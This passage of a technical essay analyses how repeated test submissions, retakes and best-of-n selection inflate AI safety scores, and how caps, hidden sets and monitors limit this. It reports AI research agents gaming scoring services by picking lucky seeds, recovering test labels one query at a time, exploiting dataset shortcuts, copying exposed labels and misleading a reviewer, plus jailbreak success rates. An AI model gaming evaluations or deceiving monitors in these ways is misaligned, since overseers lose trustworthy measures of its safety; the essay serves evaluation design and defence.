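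Competitors may also keep only the changes that clearly improve their scores, in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Suppose a team makes 500 submissions to a test of 10,000 items, keeps at most ten changes and ignores everything else about the scores. The counting argument then bounds the error at 5.0 points, compared with 13.2 if the team may keep any number of changes. But the smaller bound depends on the team's habits, which the owner of the test can't see.

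ImageNet also gets some protection from its 1,000 possible answers, which a refuse-or-answer safety test lacks.

Automated searches provide a partial check on these explanations, because they don't involve human judgment about which gains are too small to trust. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches that repeatedly adjusted a model's settings to improve its score on validation data. In about 40 percent of them, the final settings did worse on separate test data than settings the search had chosen earlier, so some of the later progress on the validation data was false. Automated search is often harmless, but an owner should not assume it will be, especially when AI agents are the competitors.

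### Why these results don't cover an attacker

Roelofs and colleagues write that their findings call into question whether limits on test reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their doubt is reasonable when developers are honestly trying to build better models and the tests are large, and the replications on uncapped tests support it. The Kaggle data can't settle the question because Kaggle's contests had caps. To measure a cap's effect, an organizer would have to randomly assign teams different caps and compare the gaps between their public and private scores.

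The doubt doesn't apply to someone trying to inflate a score. One of the Kaggle contests, which asked contestants to label each photo "dog" or "cat", drew 1,225 submissions and had 3,750 photos in the public part. If one attacker had used that many queries on random answer sheets, the majority vote would have scored about 68 percent on those photos, although its true accuracy would have been 50 percent. The contestants didn't produce false gains like that because they weren't trying to. An attacker would submit deliberately different models and use every small change in the score, so neither model similarity nor a preference for clear gains would protect the test.

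Kaggle's contestants also have a reason not to overfit, since prizes depend only on the private score. A developer, however, has an incentive to overfit if its published safety score comes from the same items it has been querying. ImageNet's server used the same items for teams' queries and their published scores, so a team under pressure to set a record could gain by breaking the cap.

Whitehill's attack stayed within Kaggle's submission cap and was exposed only on images that the leaderboard had never scored. An owner who can't be sure of developers' motives should therefore set aside a second group of items, score every submission on them without revealing the results, and use those scores for the final decision. The second group has to be large enough to detect a gap between the two groups' scores. For a model with 90 percent accuracy, distinguishing a 2-point gap from chance takes about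 1,800 items in each group.

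## Limiting retakes when the grader can be wrong

A second hidden set of items can expose overfitting, but not grader error. Grader error is most serious in tests that end in a verdict. A developer whose model fails can change it and submit it again. Each retake is a query that returns only "pass" or "fail", but the developer can stop at the first pass.

### How false passes add up

Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5 percent of the time. If a developer submits m unsafe versions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 23 percent after five attempts, 51 percent after 14 and 64 percent after 20.

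To hold the overall chance at 5 percent, the owner needs a false-pass rate per attempt of

f = 1 − 0.95^(1/m)

which is 0.26 percent for 20 attempts. Dividing 5 percent by 20 gives almost the same figure, 0.25 percent. The division is the safer rule, because the separate probabilities can't add up to more than 5 percent even if the attempts are not independent.

If false passes come only from luck in the draw of test items, the stricter standard requires a fairly small increase in the pass mark. Take a test of 1,000 prompts whose owner considers a model unsafe if its true score is 90 percent or less. With a pass mark of about 91.6 percent, a model with a true score of exactly 90 has a 5 percent chance of passing, and raising the mark to 92.7 lowers that chance to 0.26 percent. The higher mark also fails more good models. A model with a true score of 93 passes 96 percent of the time at the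 lower mark and about 67 percent of the time at the higher one. The owner has to draw new prompts for every attempt, because otherwise earlier verdicts on the same prompts will have influenced the later models.

A false-pass rate that comes from the grader is much harder to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 5 percent, the owner would have to run the test on 59 unsafe models and see every one fail. Showing that it is below 0.26 percent would take about 1,150 models. The forum post *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means very different things depending on whether the test catches 60 or 99 percent of bad models. Researchers do build misaligned models on purpose, but building a thousand that differ in relevant ways would be hard. If the owner tested 300 and all of them failed, that would show a rate below 1 percent, which is low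 enough to allow five attempts.

### Attempts that resemble each other

Successive versions of a model are usually similar, so their verdicts are correlated. The effect of this correlation depends on how the 5 percent average is spread across unsafe projects. The table shows the chance of at least one false pass.

| False-pass rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 14 attempts | 20 attempts |
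|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every project | 5% | 23% | 51% | 64% |
| 10% for half of projects, 0% for the rest | 5% | 20% | 39% | 44% |
| 50% for one project in 10, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one project in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Retakes are less dangerous when results are correlated across attempts, because a project that has failed once will probably fail again. In the last row, a cap on retakes has no effect because the projects that fool the grader do so on the first attempt.

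The figures in all four rows hold only if the developer learns nothing from failing. If each failure helps the developer raise the false-pass rate by one percentage point, from 5 to 6 to 7 percent and so on, the chance of at least one false pass reaches 51 percent after eight attempts, rather than the 14 attempts it takes at a constant 5 percent.

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) analyzed the results of 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three tests and could retake each one twice. Its statistical model estimated that 2.3 percent of students were below the minimum standard. About 17 percent of these students would pass all three tests on the first attempt, and 53 percent would pass with retakes, assuming they learned nothing between attempts. But retakes also reduced the share of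 qualified students who failed from 3.5 to 0.2 percent.

Only about 43 percent of the unqualified students would have passed in three independent sittings of the whole exam. The actual figure is higher because students keep their passes on individual parts. A developer that faces separate tests for weapons, fraud and self-harm should therefore have to pass all of them with one version of the model, especially since a change that fixes one problem can cause another.

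In *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, McManus and Ludka (2012) studied a British exam for physicians that had no cap on attempts. In the first part, taken by 39,335 candidates, average performance was still improving at the tenth attempt, so people weren't passing by luck alone. McManus and Ludka consider a fixed cap irrational because luck starts to help at the second attempt and nothing special happens at the seventh. They would instead raise the pass mark with each attempt.

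A test owner can keep the total chance of a false pass within 5 percent, however many attempts there are, by allowing a 2.5 percent chance at the first attempt, 1.25 percent at the second, and half as much each time after that. In the example with 1,000 fresh prompts, the pass mark would rise from about 91.9 at the first attempt to 92.8 at the fifth and 93.7 at the tenth. Raising the pass mark this way deals with luck better than a cap on attempts does. It does little about a model that can fool the grader on nearly every prompt, since that model will clear any pass mark.

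### How many candidates are unsafe

The false-pass rate is the chance that an unsafe model passes. Whoever relies on the verdict wants the reverse, the chance that a model that passed is unsafe, and this also depends on how many unsafe models come in. Suppose that safe models pass 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 5 percent, that attempts are independent, and that a project's versions are either all safe or all unsafe. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a project that passed is unsafe:

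| Share of projects that are unsafe | One attempt allowed | Up to 14 attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 34% |
| 90% | 33% | 82% |

A retake limit copied from a field where most candidates are sound could be far too high in a field where most are not. The owner rarely knows what share of candidates are sound, so it makes sense to calculate the limit for both a likely share and a pessimistic one.

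### Why fresh items don't catch grader error

The error in a published safety score has two parts:

published score − true safety = (published score − grader's average on fresh items) + (grader's average on fresh items − true safety)

The budgets calculated earlier from the number of test items limit only the first part, because the second doesn't depend on the number of items. If a model gives harmful replies to 10 percent of prompts and the grader misses nine in ten of those replies because they include a disclaimer, the model will score about 99 percent however many prompts there are.

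Researchers have measured how this second part grows under selection, mostly with a method called best-of-n. A language model writes n replies to the same prompt, a learned grader scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. (Here n counts replies, not test items.) The usual measure of how hard this selects is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen replies has moved from the original one:

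KL = log(n) − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of the model's replies that score below a given reply. For an ordinary reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, values near u are n·u^(n−1) times as likely as for an ordinary reply. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen replies. The average of log(u) over those replies is −1/n, so the divergence is log(n) − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

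The classic experiment is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" grader took the place of human judgment. Its preferences served to train smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then did the selecting. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small grader's own score kept going up. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

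R = d·(α − β·d)

where α and β depend on the grader. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A grader whose peak came at n = 100 would have lost the whole gain at about five million replies.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to replies that are unlike anything in the grader's training data. For instance, a grader may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the grader can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking a higher score would always improve expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. The models in the study were too weak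 to manipulate the grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

Those were GPT-3 models, but the pattern has held up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection suffers from the problem when n is large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a grader's training data can help. In their model, if a grader learns from M comparisons between pairs of replies, the largest possible gain in true quality is

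σ · sqrt( 2 · min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread in quality among replies and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence passes log(1 + 2pM), selecting harder can't raise this limit. More training data does raise it, but slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds 37 percent if p = 1 and 84 percent if p = 0.01. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and 128 prompts that the smaller graders had never seen. The peak gain closely followed the predicted square root of log M.

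Some newer selection rules reduce the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while a more pessimistic version kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that removes the problem in theory but may be too conservative in practice. For models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. This helped modestly, and no single setting worked best for every kind of grader error.

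Picking the best of 20 models is light selection by the KL measure, at 2.0 nats. Depending on the grader, true safety may already have started to fall by then. An owner can check by having experts reread replies from the selected models and seeing whether the experts' verdicts improve along with the scores.

### Selecting with a detector or training against it

A misalignment detector is a test for whether a model has goals or habits that its developer didn't intend. A developer can use it to choose among finished models, or to add a penalty to the training objective that pushes the model toward passing at each step. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) argues that using the detector to choose among models is a good idea, but training against it is doomed.

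In MacDermott's example, 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The detector passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, and a small change can make a failing misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training against the detector probably just makes that small change, so a model that passes is still only about 10 percent likely to be aligned. Suppose the developer instead trains a model with a random idea, tests it, and if it fails, discards it and starts again with another idea. The first model to pass is then 50 percent likely to be aligned, however many failed before it.

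This result differs from the earlier table's, where extra attempts made a pass less trustworthy, because the table's developer resubmits versions of a single project, which is either safe or unsafe throughout, while MacDermott's draws a new candidate each time. This selection is also mild. With these numbers, 18 percent of candidates pass, so choosing one that passes has a KL divergence of log(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, the same as taking the best of 14. Comparing that figure with the KL divergence from training would be misleading. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against using it to compare methods.

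MacDermott concedes that selection isn't enough for a developer with poor ideas and a poor detector. If 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2 percent. Passing seven independent detectors of that quality would raise it to 56 percent, but detectors that share a blind spot are not independent.

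A more serious objection is that a developer's ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard and none of the ideas work, and a 50 percent chance that 20 percent of them work. The average chance that an idea works is still 10 percent, and a model that passes at the first attempt is still 50 percent likely to be aligned. But if ten models have failed and the eleventh passes, it is only 19 percent likely to be aligned, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. This is a good reason to limit retakes or raise the pass mark even for a developer who uses the detector only to select models.

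*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes this point about correlated ideas and adds another. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. Training against the test usually lowers that ratio, but it might raise the odds before the test by more. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, the developer would be better off. Cost also matters, because at an 18 percent pass rate a developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get a pass, and each run costs $10 billion in the reply's hypothetical.

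Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, says never to train on whatever method is used to detect misbehavior, because the model will learn to hide it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to training on some measures as long as others are kept for evaluation. That policy seems workable only if the reserved measures stay unaffected by training. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a deception probe, and vice versa. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are also many ways for developers to accidentally put training pressure on behavior they meant to hold out.

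MacDermott's argument is convincing for random draws from a fixed list of ideas. But as MacDermott acknowledges, real developers use the results to decide what to try next. This puts them somewhere between selecting and training, and they get closer to training as the feedback becomes more detailed and the number of rounds grows.

### What developers disclose about retests

The blogger nostalgebraist criticized the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with Claude 4 (*nostalgebraist's shortform*). Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide that training. The released model could therefore be the first "lucky roll" to pass those tests, and still be likely to fail similar tests that Anthropic hadn't used.

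Two of the report's co-authors replied. One didn't think Anthropic had iterated very hard against the alignment assessment for this release. The other said the team's rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to delay the launch. The team didn't keep a completely strict separation between evaluations used to guide training and evaluations used to judge the result, but it gave less weight to those it had already used heavily.

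Published reports now acknowledge the practice but appear to give few counts. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* has a section on iterative evaluations. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *claude opus 4.6 system card part 2 frontier alignment*, gives numbers for one check, which looked for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, the final model, and a version trained only to be helpful. These numbers are useful, but they don't show how many versions took each safety test or how many failed.

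A developer could easily publish the number of attempts, the result of each one, and whether it influenced the next version. Evidence from outside the test is also valuable, because retesting with the same grader can't show whether a model behaves more safely in production. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and found that improving the model's performance on them also made it behave more safely in production.

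In the discussion of Claude 4, nostalgebraist also suggested that some evaluations should give feedback only rarely, ideally once, when all other work on the model is finished. If the model fails, the developer will presumably try to fix it, which makes that evaluation part of the development process. The developer then needs another evaluation in reserve, preferably with a different grader.

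## Capping submissions by AI research agents

A cap on submissions slows people down partly because their time is limited. An AI research agent can work on a single score for days without a break, and several copies can share what they learn. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which such agents had unlimited submissions, and briefly reported what happened under a cap.

### Nine agents and a scoring service

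In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels or other guidance from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

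The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent of items right and the student could reach 80, a PGR of 0.5 means the student got 70 percent right.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a slightly different starting suggestion, such as reweighting the training data, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the workspaces. An agent could send its predictions for the test items to a remote scoring service any number of times and receive a PGR each time.

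Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. With the accuracies in the example above, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6 percent of items right and 0.97 to 79.4 percent.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because with unlimited scoring the agents could tune their methods to the test set. Better evidence comes from the researchers' tests of two of the agents' methods on new datasets, where the task was to check math answers or computer code. The researchers could retune a method's settings for the new data but not change the method itself. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made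 performance worse on code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods gave no statistically significant improvement. At least one of the agents' discoveries was therefore more than an artifact of the test, but their methods vary a lot in how well they transfer.

### Four kinds of gaming

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues describe four.

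Some agents found shortcuts in the datasets. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and which groups contained more correct solutions.

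Other agents picked random seeds that happened to score well. A seed determines the random choices made in training, so the same method produces a slightly different model with each seed. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the scoring service to find the best one, trained the next generation of models from it, and then repeated the process.

Agents also recovered test labels through the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time, as described earlier. They estimated which predictions they were least sure of and queried only the five most uncertain. Models other than Claude have done this too. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to solve math, science and coding problems, and an evaluation service told them which development problems each program got right. In an ordinary run, GPT-5.3-Codex extracted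 the correct answers.

On the coding task, agents found out which solutions worked by writing and running tests on the solutions they were supposed to judge, without using the teacher or the student.

No one on Wen's team had predicted this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Because the math and coding datasets were so easy to game, the team used only the chat dataset for the main search.

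### How tight the cap had to be

Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions suppressed the agents' gaming only at very tight limits, such as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still showed the same kinds of gaming.

This finding is directly relevant to anyone setting a cap for AI agents, but it takes up only two sentences of the post. Wen and colleagues give no table of the caps they tried. They also don't say how often each kind of gaming appeared under each cap, whether the 10 submissions were for one agent or the whole team, or how high a PGR the agents reached with so few submissions.

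Even so, agents could get by on few submissions. An agent allowed ten submissions in 400 hours, for instance, can make one every 40 hours on average. A training run took less than two hours, so the agent could train at least 20 models, one after another, for every score. Most of its work needs no queries, so it can save them for when a score is most useful.

The four kinds of gaming differ in how many queries they need:

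| Kind of gaming | Queries needed | What a cap can do |
|---|---|---|
| Picking lucky seeds | One per seed | Limit the luck, though slowly |
| Recovering labels | One per label, or fewer | Limit how many labels leak |
| Dataset shortcuts | One, plus any used to find the shortcut | Slow the discovery |
| Running the code | One | Almost nothing |

A cap on seeds has to be very tight to make much difference. If all the models are equally good, the best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.2 standard errors too high, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100 and 1.5 for the best of 10. Cutting the cap from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of the false gain. A cap helps more against the repeated loop, where each generation may inherit the last winner's lucky guesses, because it limits the number of generations.

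The agents recovered labels by the slowest method, which did little damage. On a test of 1,000 items, recovering five labels can add at most 0.5 points of accuracy, or 0.025 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points. An agent that knew the coin-weighing design could do a lot of damage under a cap of 100 queries. It could recover 316 of the labels, which would raise an 80 percent score by about 6 points and the PGR by about 0.3.

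Dataset shortcuts and running the code are forms of grader error, since the scoring service rewards correct labels however the agent obtained them. An agent that has run all the coding solutions needs to submit only once, so it is hard to see how a cap of 10 would have prevented this. Wen and colleagues don't separate the four tricks, so the finding may mainly concern seeds and label recovery, or agents may have been less likely to stumble on the other two with so little feedback.

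The limit that worked happens to be close to the eight queries that a 10,000-item test can support at a tolerance of 5 points if each query uses fresh items. One-bit feedback with a limit on improvements might allow more queries, since it would restrict both seed picking and label recovery.

### A follow-up where agents submit models

In August 2026 a second team, which included some of the same researchers, published a larger experiment with different defenses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

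The agents submitted trained models, not predictions, and never saw a test item, so they could not change one answer at a time. A separate evaluator scored each model on three to five public benchmarks for the fault and combined the results in a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. It also rejected models that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions. Before each training run, a monitoring model read the agent's code and blocked the run if the code used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

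Submissions had no fixed cap, but training a model took about 30 minutes on one GPU, so five agents could submit at most about 480 models in 48 hours. They tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault. In the deception run, the agents made more than 150 attempts, and the best closed 82 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Across the ten faults, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap.

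Some of this is luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that the agents' result is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks averaged about 200 items each. With four benchmarks of that size and a starting score of 50 percent, the best of 150 useless methods would appear to close a little under a tenth of the gap. That is small compared with the 82 percent for deception, but not compared with the 26 percent for sycophancy.

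The gains carried over to tests the agents could not query. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a withheld benchmark. The selected methods also did better on almost every fault in audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to hold adversarial conversations with another. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

After the runs, a monitor scanned the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every transcript the monitor flagged. They found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran an unchanged model to get a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a banned plan. Some transcripts fall into more than one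 group. Only one attempt, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

A rule about queries can address two-thirds of these attempts. The owner could refuse to score the same method twice, or could train every leading method with several seeds and publish the average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used three seeds for the ideas human researchers contributed for comparison. The 2.4 percent rate doesn't show that the new defenses worked better than a cap, because the earlier study reported no rate and used a different task and model.

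The follow-up also suggests how much progress a moderate cap would prevent. On average, the score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of a run, which would be the first 40 submissions out of 160. In a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the last 112 of 227 submissions did not improve the score. Later gains in score may also overstate the gains in safety. In the Petri audits for deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two faults and don't treat this leveling-off as established. Still, a cap of around 40 might have sacrificed little real safety, though by Wen and colleagues' account it would probably not have stopped the gaming.

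### When the labels are in plain sight

Agents in the Anthropic studies had to work to get the answers, whereas *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they are given a file containing them. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. The agent's workspace contains a public evaluation file with its labels, while a private set stays hidden. A simulated user reports the public score after each round and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

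Thirteen models attempted every task three times, making 1,326 runs. In 403 of them, the agent exploited the public labels, mostly by copying them into its predictions or training on them. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the abstract and results give 403.) Exploitation occurred on all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 models. The judge that identified these runs, GPT-5.4, agreed with human annotators on 92 percent of sampled rounds. It missed exploitation more often than it falsely reported it, so the true number may be higher.

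More capable agents exploited the labels more. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the private data and its rate of exploitation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. If an owner finds that a cap and a request not to exploit the labels are enough for one model, they should therefore check again when a stronger model arrives.

The experiment measures how readily agents exploit labels they can see. Copying those labels takes no skill and no queries, so the results can't show how many labels an agent would recover through a scoring service. They do show that a cap on submissions is useless when the answers are exposed. In a preliminary study with a single task, GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels after 1.4 rounds on average and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6. All ten runs ended with a perfect public score and about 81 percent accuracy on the hidden data.

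On three of the tasks, four of the strongest agents also exploited sooner when the user was insistent. Their first exploit came in round 4.1 on average, compared with round 19.7 when the user was encouraging. A tight cap could conceivably have the same effect as an insistent user, because each submission would count for more, but none of these studies tested that.

### Instructions, monitors and new datasets

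The simplest alternative to a cap is to tell the agent what it may not do. In the same small comparison, Chen, Lau and colleagues found exploitation in 100 percent of runs with the default instructions. The rate fell to 75 percent when the instructions described the labels as part of a held-out test, and to 8.3 percent when they explicitly banned using the labels for training, tuning or prediction. Each setting had only 12 runs, so 8.3 percent represents one run, and the true rate could be from near zero to about 38 percent. The effect is still large, and an owner should always include such a ban.

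A low rate of cheating can still spoil a result if the owner keeps only the best run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents 40 counted experiments each to improve a model that predicts flight delays. They wrote down what each data file was for and scored the final models on a million flights that the agents never saw. Ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, and seven of those had the seven highest scores in the study. If seven in 312 runs cheat this successfully, the chance that the best run is one of them is about 20 percent with 10 runs and 68 percent with 50.

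Scoring on the hidden flights did not expose these runs. Some of the agents had trained on the labeled evaluation file, which came from the same year as the hidden flights, so their models did predict those flights better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every delivered program used the evaluation data and reading each suspicious case. Competition organizers can enforce rules about method only through this kind of inspection.

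Monitors can read much of the agents' code and transcripts. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, one monitor checked code before it ran and another searched the transcripts afterward. Lu and colleagues tested their auditing agent on eight runs in which they pressured the audited agent to cheat by withholding access that its program needed. The audited agent broke the rules in seven runs, and the auditor agreed with a human on all eight, but eight cases are too few to establish a miss rate. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models might not.

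Entirely new datasets are a better test of whether a discovery is useful. New items of a slightly different kind may not be enough. Wen and colleagues included such items in their tests, but on math and coding, the methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on them. The researchers recommend letting agents work on several datasets and then testing the results on completely new ones.

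Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored a team of agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap and made the model worse by 11.9 percent of the gap. Refusing more requests also raised models' scores on single jailbreak benchmarks. On HarmBench, one of these, methods that failed a separate check for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for methods that passed. A cap on submissions would not have revealed the poor transfer between benchmarks or the excessive refusals.

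New data can also lower the scores of agents that followed the rules. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the flight models on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained.

A dataset is no longer an unseen test once someone has used it to make a choice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their withheld benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further, so for that decision they treat it as a validation set and use Petri, which they hadn't used to select anything, as the test. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) builds this separation into its rules. An agent has four hours to improve a program and can check a quick substitute score as often as it likes. When the time is up, only its source code goes to the final evaluation, which the agent can't query. Each agent therefore has a budget of one submission for the final score and can't revise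 its program in response to the result. An agent could still overfit on some tasks, because their substitute score comes from the same data as the final test.

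## Setting attempt limits for deployed safeguards

A limit on users of a deployed model has to guard against a single harmful reply, whereas the limits described so far protect a test score. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted misuse goals on which a safeguard fails within a stated number of attempts.

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

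1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula gave the chance of a false pass when developers retake a test. With p = 1 percent, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100. Solving for k gives the largest limit that keeps the attacker's chance below a chosen level c:

k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For c = 5 percent, the limit is 5 attempts if p is 1 percent, 51 if p is 0.1 percent and 512 if p is 0.01 percent. Many honest users send more than 51 messages in a week, so a cap on all queries can rarely be this strict. A provider can be much stricter about queries that look like misuse.

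### When some goals are easier than others

Real success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which prompt injection attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If p had stayed at 4.7 percent, the rate would have been 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8 percent on one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With a constant p, the rate would have passed 98 percent by the 20th.

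This is probably because p varies between goals. As with retakes, a safeguard that has held several times on one goal will probably hold again. As long as attempts are independent, this variation can only lower the curve, so the formula with the average p gives an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying without adapting. An attacker who learns from refusals can exceed that limit.

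Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution across goals. This is a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The average p is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many goals have a p close to zero. For large k, the success rate is then about

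S(k) = 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of goals that are still safe by 10^(−α), or 0.40 when α is 0.4. The table shows the effect for three safeguards that all fail on 1 percent of single attempts.

| How p varies between goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
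|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4 | 1% | 9% | 40% | 73% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.2 | 1% | 8% | 30% | 55% |

To estimate the curve for a real model, the tester makes m attempts at every goal, counts the successes on each, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester can then extend the measured success rate to a larger number of attempts:

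S(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(m)) · (m/k)^α

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict success after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline.

The shortcut is less exact for a well-protected model. In the second row of the table, it extrapolates from 40 percent after 100 attempts to 76 percent after 1,000, but the correct figure is 73 percent. Feng and colleagues correct for this by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to each number of attempts, which removes the error in this example. The correction matters most when β is large, as it is when p is low on average.

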